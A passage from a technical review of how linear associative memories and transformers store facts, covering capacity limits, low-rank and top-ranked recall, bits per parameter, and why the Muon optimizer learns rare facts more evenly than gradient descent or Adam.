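In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently found the same limit using methods from statistical physics. They give a quick argument for its general form. A matrix chosen without regard to the facts gets each query right with probability 1/N. If the queries were independent, it would get all of them right with probability e^(−N ln N). A matrix has d² adjustable numbers, and searching over their values can find solutions that have a probability of only about e^(−d²),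 so N ln N can be about as large as d². To find the exact constant, they studied an easier problem in which each query has its own set of wrong answers. In their experiments, memories for both problems began to fail at the same loads. The proofs confirm that both have the limit 1/2.

The distribution of scores shows how the best matrix outperforms the Hebbian rule. Under the Hebbian rule, correct scores vary as much as wrong ones, so some exceed the highest wrong score by more than necessary while others don't exceed it at all. When Giorlandino and colleagues trained memories with 150 dimensions, the wrong scores kept their bell-shaped distribution, but the correct scores gathered in a narrow band just above the level that the highest wrong score usually reaches. The trained matrix raises each correct score about as far as necessary and little further.

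In their proof, Barnfield and colleagues build a matrix that works similarly. They reserve a small share of the dimensions and apply the Hebbian rule in the rest. Below the limit, only a small fraction of queries then have a margin that is negative or too small. The reserved dimensions store just those pairs, each with a weight that makes up its shortfall. Because these pairs are few, they hardly interfere with one another or with the other facts. Whether ordinary training finds such a matrix, and in how many steps, depends on the optimizer.

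Each comparison between a correct and a wrong answer gives an inequality that W must satisfy. Above a load of 1/2, one can multiply these inequalities by positive numbers and add them to get 0 > 0, so no matrix can satisfy them all. The Polish and Indonesian flag example failed for the same reason, with only four inequalities. An earlier version of the paper left a gap between what was proved possible and what was proved impossible, and the researchers closed it with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

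Real memories approach the limit slowly, and from above. Barnfield and colleagues trained memories of seven sizes and found that the transition came at loads greater than 1/2, drifting down only gradually as d increased. They conjecture that the smallest sufficient dimension satisfies

$$d^2 = N\,(2\ln N - 3\ln\ln N)$$

up to smaller terms. A fit to their simulations gave −2.97 in place of the −3. Without the smaller terms, the formula allows about 67,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, a load of 0.74. Even for a trillion pairs the load would be 0.61. The figure of 46,500 is thus probably a considerable underestimate for a memory of that size.

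The theorem assumes random embeddings, but Giorlandino and colleagues note that the components of the random vectors may be correlated or differ in scale without changing the capacity, because W can undo such distortions. Each vector must still be independent of the others, so the theorem does not cover embeddings that form clusters. In a real model, the vectors for France and Italy probably resemble each other more than either resembles the vector for thulium.

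### Matrices of low rank

Some matrices in a transformer have fewer than d² free numbers because they are the product of two narrower ones. An attention head, for example, compresses a vector from d to m dimensions and then expands it back to d, so the product of its value and output matrices is a d-by-d matrix of rank at most m.

Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the capacity of such matrices at rank m from the singular values of a random matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in each of d perpendicular directions. The limiting load is half the m largest singular values' share of the sum of all the squared singular values. The largest few account for much of that sum, so capacity falls more slowly than rank. The paper gives limits of 0.31 for rank d/4 and 0.46 for rank d/2, although its formula gives 0.45 for rank d/2.

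In 1,000 dimensions, a matrix of rank 250 could therefore hold about 30,000 pairs. Its two factors have half a million entries in total, so it keeps nearly two-thirds of a full-rank matrix's capacity with half the weights. A matrix of rank 500 could hold about 42,000 pairs but saves no weights, since its two factors have as many entries as a full matrix. For one attention head of GPT-2 small, which compresses 768 dimensions to 64, the formula gives nearly 9,000 pairs. The head that looks up capital cities in that model needs far fewer, so capacity probably doesn't limit it.

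Below these loads, the proof shows that some low-rank matrix recalls all pairs. Above them, the researchers have ruled out such a matrix only for an easier problem in which each pair has its own wrong answers, though memories trained on the original problem failed at the same loads. Anthropic's Claude wrote the first version of the proof.

### When the answer only has to rank near the top

An early layer of a transformer can leave a few strong candidates for later layers to select from. Barnfield and colleagues therefore studied a weaker goal, in which the correct answer's score only has to exceed the average score of its strongest competitors. If these make up a fraction r of all competitors, the correct answer must rank within the top fraction r.

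For a fixed r, the logarithm disappears from the limit. Nearly all queries can meet this goal as long as

$$\frac{N}{d^2}<\frac{1}{(1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa)+\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)},$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution function, and κ is the average of its top fraction r. The researchers confirmed the formula in simulations with 400 and 600 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions it gives these limits:

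| Top fraction r | Pairs | Lowest rank of a correct answer, for nearly all queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 246,000 | about 9,700th |
| 1% | 123,000 | about 475th |
| 0.1% | 81,000 | about 31st |

The ranks in the last column are better than the goal requires, because beating the average of a group is harder than beating its lowest member. These ranks arise because the trained matrix leaves a correct score unchanged if interference happens to have pushed it above a certain level, and raises all other correct scores to exactly that level.

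A memory loaded well beyond its limit for exact recall can thus still narrow 123,000 answers to a few hundred. When r = 1/N, which leaves a single competitor, the formula reduces to the limit d²/(2 ln N) to leading order. But the proof covers only lists that are a fixed share of all answers, and it is not known how the two regimes connect.

### When many queries share an answer

So far each query has had its own answer, but in many real relations several queries share one. Nearly two hundred countries share a handful of continents, and thousands of nouns share a few grammatical genders. Nichani and colleagues point out that the capacity of a linear memory can then fall from order d² to order d.

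Their variance calculation shows why the Hebbian rule produces more interference when queries share answers. If every query has its own answer, each interfering pair adds the product of two small dot products to a wrong answer's score, which is about 1/d. With shared answers, the score of a wrong answer j also includes a term for each query that j correctly answers. The first dot product in that term is between j's vector and itself, so it equals 1 and the term is about 1/√d. If 46,500 queries are divided equally among five answers in 1,000 dimensions, each wrong score includes 9,300 of these larger terms. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 0.22 when all answers differ.

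A better matrix cannot avoid the problem. If there are only two answers, recall depends only on the difference between their scores,

$$(u_1-u_2)^\top W e_i .$$

The first two factors multiply to a single vector of d numbers, and nothing else in W affects the choice between the two answers. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a single vector can sort only about 2d random queries into two random classes. With M answers, at most (M − 1)d numbers matter, so a linear memory can use all its weights only if it has more than d different answers to choose from.

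### Which facts a small memory should keep

A memory too small for all the facts must lose some. In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) studied which ones are lost when embeddings are random and query frequencies follow a power law with exponent β. They considered matrices that are weighted sums of the outer products of answers with queries, and measured the share of queries, weighted by frequency, that the memory answers wrongly. Their simulations used few distinct answers, so capacity was of order d.

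Giving every pair the same weight works if d is large enough for all of them. If it is not, interference overwhelms common and rare facts alike. Weighting each pair by its frequency protects the common facts but sharply limits how many facts can be recalled. The strongest pairs produce most of the interference, so a pair is lost once its squared weight falls below about 1/d of theirs. With β = 2, the weight of the pair with frequency rank x is proportional to 1/x², so only about the first d^(1/4) pairs survive. For d = 10,000, that is around ten facts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

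The best strategy is to store roughly the d most common pairs with equal weights and leave out the rest. The error then falls as

$$d^{-(\beta-1)}\quad\text{instead of}\quad d^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)} .$$

For β = 2, reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many dimensions under the first law and 10,000 times as many under the second. Simulations with 100 queries and five answers matched both laws. Cabannes and colleagues also proved that no other choice of weights can improve on the first law in general.

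This result suggests that ordinary training starts inefficiently, because the first step of gradient descent weights facts by frequency, which wastes capacity. Later steps even out the weights, but nothing in the loss makes gradient descent drop a chosen set of rare facts and weight the others equally.

Limited data also causes errors, even with unlimited memory, because the memory cannot recall a pair that never occurred in training. After T examples, this part of the error is about T^(−(1−1/β)), which has the same exponent as the scaling law for training steps. It adds to the error from limited memory. With β = 2 and 1,000 dimensions, and again ignoring constants, the size of the memory matters more than the amount of data only after about a million examples.

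### Adding a hidden layer

The capacity of a linear memory depends on d alone, and all parts of a transformer share the same d. Adding hidden neurons enlarges a feed-forward layer without changing d. With m hidden neurons, the layer's two matrices contain 2md weights. Nichani and colleagues proved that such a layer can store a number of pairs proportional to md, up to logarithmic factors.

Their construction makes the overlaps between queries smaller. The first matrix consists of random numbers, so each hidden neuron responds to a random mixture of the query's components. The second matrix follows a modified Hebbian rule. For each neuron, it adds up all the answer vectors, multiplying each by a polynomial of that neuron's input for the matching query. When there are many neurons, their random responses average out and leave an output of approximately

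$$F(e_i)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{N}u_k\,(e_k\cdot e_i)^q ,$$

where q is the degree of the polynomial. A linear Hebbian memory has q = 1. In 1,000 dimensions, two queries typically overlap by 0.03, and with q = 3 that becomes 0.00003. The overlap of the query with itself is still 1, so the correct answer keeps its full strength.

With a limited number of neurons, the averaging leaves noise with a variance of about N/(md), so N cannot grow much faster than md. The rigorous proof adjusts the construction and assumes that the nonlinear function is a polynomial. It gives no exact constant, so the advantage over a linear memory of the same size remains unclear.

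The researchers trained layers whose nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, and counted a set of pairs as stored if accuracy reached 99 per cent. When all answers differed, the md required to store N pairs grew in proportion to N ln N, as in the linear memory. When 32 answers served all queries, it grew in proportion to N. The nonlinearity thus removes the bottleneck that shared answers create in a linear memory, where at most 31d numbers could have affected which answer was chosen.

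### Capacity in bits

To compare different architectures, one can count how much information they store. If each of N queries has one of M equally likely answers, there are M^N possible lists of facts. A memory of B bits can distinguish only 2^B lists, so perfect recall requires

$$B\ge N\log_2 M .$$

Nichani and colleagues extended this argument to memories too small to hold every fact. The expected cross-entropy loss is at least ln M multiplied by the total frequency of the facts beyond the B/log₂ M most common ones. No storage method can do better than using its bits for the most common facts. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent β, the loss cannot fall faster than B^(−(β−1)).

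For the linear memory with as many answers as queries, N log₂ N bits spread over d² weights come to

$$\frac{N\log_2 N}{d^2}=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\cdot\frac{N\ln N}{d^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\approx 0.72$$

bits per weight at the limit. The Hebbian rule reaches 0.18. In 1,000 dimensions, the conjectured 67,000 pairs would raise the best figure to about 1.1. These numbers measure information about the facts and not the space a weight takes up in a computer. Nichani and colleagues showed that a Hebbian memory still works if one rounds each weight to a number of bits proportional to ln d.

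The calculation counts the numbers in W but not those in the embeddings. Nichani and colleagues justify this by treating the embeddings as global quantities that the rest of the network also uses and that one memory cannot change. But at 46,500 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the query and answer embeddings contain 93 million numbers, compared with one million in W. Counting them would reduce the capacity to less than 0.01 bits per number.

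### Bits per parameter in language models

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of GPT-style transformers by training them on strings of random tokens. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement had to come from memorization. A model that has memorized a string gives it a high probability, and a compression program can use the model's probabilities to encode the string in fewer bits. The researchers added up the bits saved over the whole training set. As they enlarged the set, the total rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

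For models with between 80,000 and 6.9 million parameters, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the precision added only 9 per cent. Models trained on ordinary text, which contains patterns, also memorized up to a certain capacity. Beyond that point, they memorized less about individual examples and learned more about the patterns they share. A linear memory for random pairs can't do this, because the pairs have no shared patterns to learn.

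Other measurements give different figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter for transformers trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small low-rank matrices trained while the original model stays unchanged. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the largest dataset gave the highest reading.

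These figures cannot be used to rank the linear memory against these models, because the experiments with whole transformers divide by all trained parameters, including the embeddings, which make up most of the total in the smallest models. Trained embeddings can also store facts. The adapter is closer to the linear memory in this respect, because its inputs and outputs come from a frozen model whose parameters are not counted.

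The experiments also differ in what counts as success. The limit of 0.72 requires the correct answer to rank first for every query, whereas Morris and colleagues gave partial credit whenever a model made a string more probable than chance. A memory loaded with 123,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions would fail the first test but would count as storing a good deal of information under the second, since it narrows each answer to a few hundred candidates. The adapter study used a stricter measure that ignores partly learned sequences, which may be one reason its figure is lower than that of Morris and colleagues.

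Finally, 0.72 is the most that any matrix can achieve in the limit of large d, while the other figures come from particular training runs on models of particular sizes. The close match with the 0.78 for random labels is therefore probably a coincidence. The more robust match is that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in both the theory and the transformer experiments.

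## How the optimizer divides effort between common and rare facts

With orthogonal embeddings and clean data, gradient descent learns rare facts slowly but never worsens their recall. When embeddings overlap, training on a common fact can push a rare one towards the wrong answer. The outcome depends partly on the optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. With Muon, an optimizer from 2024, the model learns common and rare facts at nearly the same speed. Several groups have used the linear associative memory to explain why Muon trains language models faster than older optimizers.

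### How a common fact displaces a rare one

Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, analysed two facts with overlapping query embeddings. Let a be the dot product of the two queries, and suppose that the answers are orthogonal and all vectors have length one. Each step of gradient descent then changes the margin Δ₁ of the first fact by

$$2\eta\left(\frac{p_1}{1+e^{\Delta_1}}-a\,\frac{p_2}{1+e^{\Delta_2}}\right).$$

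Training on the fact itself contributes the positive term, and interference from the other fact contributes the negative one. The same formula with the indices swapped gives the change in Δ₂. If a is zero or negative, the facts do not compete, and one step gets both right.

Suppose the queries for France and Italy overlap by 0.8, as in the three-capital example, and France makes up 90 per cent of the training examples. With a step size of one, the first step raises the margin for France to 0.82 and lowers the margin for Italy to −0.62. Italy's margin keeps falling to about −1.3 at step 8. By then the error for France is too small for its interference to outweigh the training on Italy. Italy's margin starts to rise and becomes positive after about 50 steps. In the long run both margins grow logarithmically, with France ahead by ln(p₁/p₂), or 2.2.

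Larger steps make the early damage worse but shorten it. With a step size of 10, Italy's margin immediately drops to −6.2 and is positive after the fifth step. The average loss can also oscillate. If the overlap is 0.95 and the common fact makes up 75 per cent of the data, steps of size 10 take the loss from 0.69 to 1.16, then down to 0.50 and up again to 0.75. Cabannes and colleagues proved that both margins eventually become positive at any step size, even when the loss spikes like this. They observed similar behaviour in small transformers.

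This recovery requires linearly independent query embeddings, so there must be at least as many dimensions as facts. In an example with two dimensions, two answers and more queries than dimensions, the researchers showed that competition can erase most of the facts. Cross-entropy training can then settle on a matrix that recalls fewer facts than another matrix of the same size, because it minimises the average loss rather than the number of errors.

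### What Muon does to a gradient

Muon starts from the same gradient matrix as gradient descent and computes its singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix A as a sum of outer products,

$$A=\sum_k s_k\,a_k b_k^\top ,$$

in which the vectors a_k are perpendicular to one another and have length one, as do the vectors b_k. The positive numbers s_k are the singular values. Muon replaces every nonzero singular value with one and subtracts the result, multiplied by the step size, from the weights:

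$$W\;\leftarrow\;W-\eta\sum_k a_k b_k^\top .$$

Computing an exact decomposition is slow for large matrices, so practical versions approximate it with about five rounds of matrix multiplication. They apply the approximation to a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone.

For orthogonal facts, the decomposition comes close to a list of the facts. Take the Paris and Tokyo example, give France a frequency of 0.9 and Japan 0.1, and leave out the terms that push down wrong answers. The first step of gradient descent then adds a multiple of

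$$0.9\,u_1e_1^\top+0.1\,u_2e_2^\top .$$

This is already a singular value decomposition, with singular values 0.9 and 0.1. Muon sets both to one and adds u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ, the Hebbian matrix from the first example. Muon doesn't need to be given the vectors that represent France and Japan, because it gets these directions from the gradient.

The wrong-answer terms complicate this, and Li and colleagues use the frequency groups to control them. When W starts at zero, training treats all facts in a group alike, so the size of a wrong-answer term depends only on which groups the query and the answer belong to. If queries from one group are combined with coefficients that add up to zero, such as France minus Japan when the two are equally common, the wrong-answer terms cancel. The gradient then maps this combination to the matching combination of answers, multiplied by a number that Muon replaces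 with one. Each group of C facts has C − 1 independent combinations of this kind. The only other directions are the averages over each of the G groups, and each average has only a small effect on any one of its C facts.

Muon's step is therefore close to the identity matrix when written with one row per answer and one column per query. Each entry is within (G + 1)/C of the corresponding entry of the identity. With ten groups of 1,000 facts, this bound is 0.011, so every fact's margin grows by the step size to within about 2 per cent, however common the fact is. With ten groups of ten, the size that Li and colleagues simulated, the bound is 1.1, which is too large to guarantee that the margins grow at all. Muon still learned common and rare facts about equally well in that simulation, which suggests that the bound is looser than necessary. However, the most common group there was only three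 times as common as the rarest, a much milder imbalance than in ordinary text.

### How much faster Muon is

Without label noise and with a step size of one, every margin is about t after t steps of Muon. The loss is then

$$L(t)\approx\ln\bigl(1+(N-1)e^{-t}\bigr)\approx N e^{-t}$$

once t is well above ln N. For 100 pairs it falls to 0.0045 after ten steps. In the earlier example, gradient descent needed 10,000 steps to bring even the common pairs to a similar loss.

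Using the same step size for both optimizers exaggerates this contrast. A Muon step of size one raises every margin by about one, whereas the first gradient step of that size raises the margin of a rare pair in the example by 0.002. With orthogonal embeddings and clean data, gradient descent can take much larger steps. A single step of size 5,000 would give the rare pairs a margin of 10 and the common pairs a margin of 90, reducing the loss on every pair to 0.0045 or less. The exponential speed-up therefore disappears if gradient descent uses the best step size instead of a fixed one.

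Label noise makes the comparison more informative because it limits the step size of gradient descent. It also creates a difficulty for Muon. A gradient step shrinks as the errors shrink, but a Muon step does not, since its singular values are always one. Each margin climbs steadily to the best value Δ* and then jumps back and forth around it by about one step. Near the optimum the excess loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so it stays at around η². For a run of T steps, the best choice is a step size just large enough to reach Δ* by the end, which is about Δ*/T. Since Δ* grows like ln N, Li and colleagues obtain

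$$L(T)-L^{*}\;\lesssim\;\left(\frac{\ln N}{T}\right)^{2}.$$

With 100 pairs and 10 per cent noise, Δ* is 6.8. A run of 50 steps therefore needs a step size of 0.136, and being one step away from the optimum adds 0.0008 to the loss. Taking ten times as many steps reduces this excess to a hundredth of its value. For gradient descent with β = 2, the same increase lowers the lower bound on the excess loss only to about a third. The comparison is fair in the most important respect, because the bound for gradient descent already allows the largest stable step size.

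Another result in the paper, a speed-up by a factor of C when the number of groups is fixed, assumes equal step sizes. The largest stable step for gradient descent is proportional to C, so tuning the step size would remove most of the difference.

Li and colleagues tested whether Muon outperforms gradient descent only because its steps keep a constant length. They simulated normalized gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its overall size. This was faster than plain gradient descent but slower than Muon, so normalization explains only part of Muon's speed. Normalization does not explain why Muon learns facts more evenly, since normalized gradient descent still left a wide gap between the probabilities of the best-learned and worst-learned facts. Dividing by a single number cannot close that gap, because a gradient that is nine times larger for one fact than for another keeps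 that ratio.

### Sign descent and the choice of coordinates

Most language models have been trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight. They keep running averages of each weight's gradient and of the squared gradient, and divide the first by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, the result is just the sign of the gradient. Theorists therefore study a simplified Adam called sign descent, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount.

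Sign descent also removes differences in size, but it does so for each entry of W, and an entry usually mixes many facts. In the Paris and Tokyo example, the weighted sum of outer products is

$$0.9\,u_1e_1^\top+0.1\,u_2e_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.26\\0.54&0.48\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries are positive, so sign descent adds the same amount to each of them, and the information about Japan almost disappears. If the embeddings lay along the coordinate axes instead, the matrix would have 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and sign descent would treat the two facts equally. A step of size one gives these margins:

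| Optimizer | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Muon | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sign descent, embeddings as in the example | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| Sign descent, embeddings along the axes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues proved that sign descent matches Muon if it first converts the gradient into the coordinates of the facts. When the wrong-answer terms are included, this version of sign descent moves each margin twice as far per step as Muon does. But the conversion requires knowing all the query and answer embeddings in advance, which is impossible in a real network. Muon doesn't require this knowledge, because rotating the embeddings only rotates its update.

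In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about a single step that brings the best-learned fact close to certainty. With Muon, the worst-learned fact is almost equally certain after that step. With sign descent, some orthogonal embeddings give perfect balance, while for others the probability of the worst-learned fact shrinks towards zero at least as fast as N to the power −0.3. Gradient descent is unbalanced for all orthogonal embeddings, and its exponent is −15/16 if a fifth of the facts make up 80 per cent of the data.

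In the simulations of Li and colleagues, sign descent and AdamW both oscillated and learned the facts unevenly. This result is weak evidence against the two methods, because every optimizer used a step size of 0.75. For a 100-by-100 matrix, a sign step has ten times the overall length of a Muon step of the same nominal size, and unless the coordinates fit the facts, much of the step goes in unhelpful directions. A smaller step would have reduced the oscillation, but it would not have restored the information about rare facts that is lost when only the signs are kept.

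### More facts than dimensions

These proofs require orthogonal embeddings and therefore no more facts than dimensions. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, removed this restriction by using random embeddings, with frequencies that follow a power law with exponent β > 1. They asked how many of the most common facts the memory recalls after one step from zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the answers are

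$$d^{\,1/(2\beta)}\ \text{for gradient descent}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d^{\,1+1/(2\beta)}\ \text{for Muon}.$$

The first gradient step weights each fact by its frequency, so the fact at frequency rank i has a signal of about i^(−β). Interference from the most common facts then hides every fact whose signal is below 1/√d, as in the frequency-weighted memories described earlier.

The largest singular values of the gradient belong mainly to the most common facts, but a typical singular value is only about d^(−β). Muon raises the typical value to one, which amplifies the signal from rarer facts by a factor of about d^β, while the noise stays around 1/√d. The fact with frequency rank i then has a signal of about (d/i)^β, capped at one, which falls below the noise only at rank d^(1+1/(2β)).

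With β = 1.5 and 1,000 dimensions, the formulas give a capacity of ten facts for gradient descent and 10,000 for Muon. At rank 10,000, the amplified signal is (1/10)^1.5 = 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. A single Muon step therefore stores ten times as many facts as there are dimensions, but fewer than the roughly 46,500 that the best matrix could hold. These counts are rough because the proved bound for Muon also contains a factor of (ln d)^(−2−5/β), which is about 0.00003 here. The theorem establishes how capacity grows with d, but not how large it is. Simulations with 100,000 facts matched the predicted exponents for both optimizers.

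Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to correct for the curvature of the loss, has the same one-step capacity as Muon. However, Kim and colleagues found that Muon lost some of its capacity when the query embeddings varied much more in some directions than in others, while Newton's method did not. Embeddings in trained models may well be uneven in this way.

### Why Muon needs large batches

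Language models do not train on all their data at once. Each step uses a random batch of B examples, and a fact that is missing from the batch contributes no correct-answer term to the gradient. A fact with frequency p_i is likely to appear only if p_i is above about 1/B, so one step cannot recover much more than the B^(1/β) most common facts. For β = 1.5 and 1,000 dimensions, the predictions are:

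| Batch size | Facts recalled after one gradient step | Facts recalled after one Muon step |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at a batch size of about √d, because interference already hides the rarer facts that a larger batch would add. Muon keeps benefiting up to a batch size of about d^(β+1/2). In simulations with β = 1.5, both optimizers improved at about the same rate up to a batch size of roughly 100, and beyond that only Muon improved much further.

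Momentum should relax this condition in practice. With the common coefficient of 0.95, the running average covers roughly the last 20 batches, so a fact absent from the current batch can still influence the step. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Li and colleagues include momentum in their proofs.

### Does the advantage last?

Kim and colleagues extended the analysis to several steps by assuming that a fact disappears from the gradient as soon as the memory recalls it. For β = 1.5, with all the data in every batch, the number of recalled facts is then d raised to the following powers:

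| Step | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.91 |

Gradient descent stays exactly three steps behind Muon. At first this is a difference of a factor of d, but the gap narrows because both sequences approach the maximum of 2. Once the memory has recalled the d most common facts, no small set of facts dominates the gradient, so equalizing the gradient's singular values brings little further benefit. In simulations without the simplifying assumption, Muon also led early and the two optimizers reached similar final capacity.

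This seems to contradict the scaling law of Li and colleagues, in which Muon's advantage keeps growing with training time, but the two analyses differ in step size. In the analysis of Kim and colleagues, gradient descent keeps up only by enormously increasing its step size as it moves on to rarer facts, and they report that this schedule is numerically unstable. With label noise, common facts keep contributing to the gradient, so such large steps would push their margins far from the optimum. How long Muon stays ahead therefore depends on how noisy the data are and how far one can safely raise the step size of gradient descent. Real text is noisy in this sense, since many different words can follow the same prompt.

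### Changing the optimizer in one part of a transformer

If Muon works by storing facts more evenly, it should help most in the parts of a transformer that act as memories. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps on web text, using Muon for some of the weights and Adam for the rest. The query-key weights in the table determine which positions attention selects.

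| Weights trained with Muon | Final validation loss | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query-key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value-output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value-output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All attention and feed-forward | 3.565 | 100% |

The 94 per cent is less striking than it looks, because the value-output and feed-forward weights together make up about five-sixths of the weights in the table's last row. Comparing query-key with value-output weights gives better evidence, because there are equally many of both, yet Muon brought five times as much improvement on the value-output weights. Results were similar for a model with a different type of feed-forward layer and for one with 700 million weights.

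The experiment shows where the benefit occurs but does not link it to rare facts, because the loss averages over all the text. Weights that copy and transform content could also benefit from Muon for reasons unrelated to storing facts. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the smaller model on questions about invented people, such as where they were born and which university they attended. The most common person had 196,608 training examples, while each of the 16,384 rarest had six. A person's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to their rank, which corresponds to β = 1, just outside the range that the scaling laws cover.

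Muon, Adam and gradient descent with momentum all learned the facts about people who appeared often in the training data almost perfectly. For people who appeared rarely, Muon was clearly better than Adam, and Adam was better than gradient descent. Using Muon only on the value-output and feed-forward weights greatly reduced the gap between the two groups, whereas using it on the query-key weights had little effect. This experiment supports the memory explanation more directly than the other transformer experiments do, because the benefit appeared in the predicted weights and for the predicted facts.

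Muon also produced a more even spread of singular values in the trained weights than Adam did, as one would expect if it stored common and rare facts with similar strength. But the spread was also more even in the query-key weights, where using Muon hardly improved the loss. An even spread therefore doesn't by itself improve a model or show that facts are stored well.

### Digits and a small language model

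Li and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer. They kept about 6,000 training images each of the digits 1 to 3, half as many of each digit from 4 to 6, and a quarter as many of each from 7 to 9. Muon without momentum learned faster than gradient descent and had a smaller accuracy gap between common and rare digits. With momentum, it matched AdamW on the common digits and beat it on the rare ones. All the optimizers used a step size of 0.005, so some of these differences may be due to how well that step size suited each optimizer.

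They also trained language models of the LLaMA type, with about 100 million weights, on up to 10 billion tokens. For each amount of data D, they tried seven step sizes between 0.000125 and 0.008 and kept the best result. They then fitted the curve

$$L(D)=L^{*}+a\,D^{-\gamma}$$

to the results for each optimizer. The fitted exponent γ was larger for Muon than for gradient descent, so its excess loss fell faster as the data increased. This agrees with the direction of the scaling laws, but it tests them only loosely. A larger exponent could have many causes, and the experiment did not measure rare facts separately. Both optimizers also had the same range of step sizes, although in the memory simulations gradient descent needed a step size 25 times larger to make comparable progress. If its best step size here was above 0.008, the experiment overstates Muon's advantage. It also leaves out Adam,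 the optimizer that Muon would usually replace.

### Explanations that do not depend on rare facts

Li, Di and colleagues (2026) found in *Muon Learns Facts Better* that Muon has an advantage even when all facts are equally common, because the parts of those facts can still differ in frequency. In their model, a simplified attention layer has to combine a subject and a relation to find the answer. If there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation, and gradient descent learns the relations first. At that stage, the model may answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of some other country. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subjects took about twice as long to learn as the relations under gradient descent, but about the same time under Muon.

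Their other mechanism does not depend on how often a fact appears. Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the model approaches certainty about an answer, whereas Muon's steps stay nearly full size. This would help with common and rare facts alike. It does less to explain an advantage over Adam, because Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, which also keeps steps from shrinking.

Kim and colleagues separated the explanations by varying only the token frequencies in a task where small two-layer transformers had to repeat a pairing from earlier in the sequence. When all tokens were equally common, Muon and AdamW performed about equally well. As the frequencies became more unequal, AdamW got much worse and Muon hardly changed. This supports the frequency explanation, at least for copying from the context. The prediction about batch size failed in the same experiments because Muon reached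 nearly perfect accuracy with smaller batches than the other optimizers. The researchers suggest that the number of rare items in a batch was not the main limit on this task.

Learning everything at the same speed can also do harm. Li, Di and colleagues discuss experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues in which a simplified Muon lacked gradient descent's tendency to learn simple patterns first. This sometimes made it harder for a network to find structure shared by several tasks, or led it to rely on accidental regularities in the training data. This harm cannot arise in a linear associative memory with orthogonal embeddings, because the facts have no common structure to find.

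## Finding the query in a sentence: what attention adds

So far the memory has received a finished query embedding for "France, capital of". A transformer receives separate tokens and has to find the relevant ones before it can look up the answer. Nichani and colleagues designed an artificial task that requires both steps and is simple enough to analyse.

### The subject-relation task

The task has S subjects and R relations, so there are N = SR facts. Each training sequence contains one subject and one relation at random positions. Noise tokens fill the other positions, and a marker ends the sequence. The model must then predict the answer. For example, if a sequence has "France" in third place and "capital of" in seventh, the correct next token is "Paris".

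Each relation has its own set of at most D possible answers, and these sets do not overlap, so a token that serves as a capital can't also be an answer to "largest city of". This assumption makes the task easier than it is in real language.

The model is a one-layer transformer with several attention heads followed by an MLP. Its token embeddings are random vectors.

### Two places to store the facts

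Nichani and colleagues showed by construction that such a model can solve the task perfectly. Attention first removes the noise. Each head has a list of subjects and relations, and its query-key matrix is the sum of the outer products of the listed tokens' embeddings with the end marker's embedding. This matrix is a Hebbian memory of which tokens to attend to. If its entries are large enough, the softmax gives nearly all the weight to listed tokens. Because the embeddings overlap, one head can list somewhat fewer than d tokens, so the heads together must be wide enough to cover all S + R subjects and relations.

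The value-output matrices can then store the facts by mapping each token to the sum of all the answers associated with it. "France" maps to Paris plus euro plus French, and "capital of" maps to Paris plus Tokyo plus Rome and so on. When the model adds the two results, Paris appears twice and every other answer at most once, so Paris gets the highest score.

This method fails on the Polish and Indonesian flags. Both "top stripe" and "bottom stripe" have white and red among their answers, so white and red would tie at 2. The rule that relations never share answers excludes such cases.

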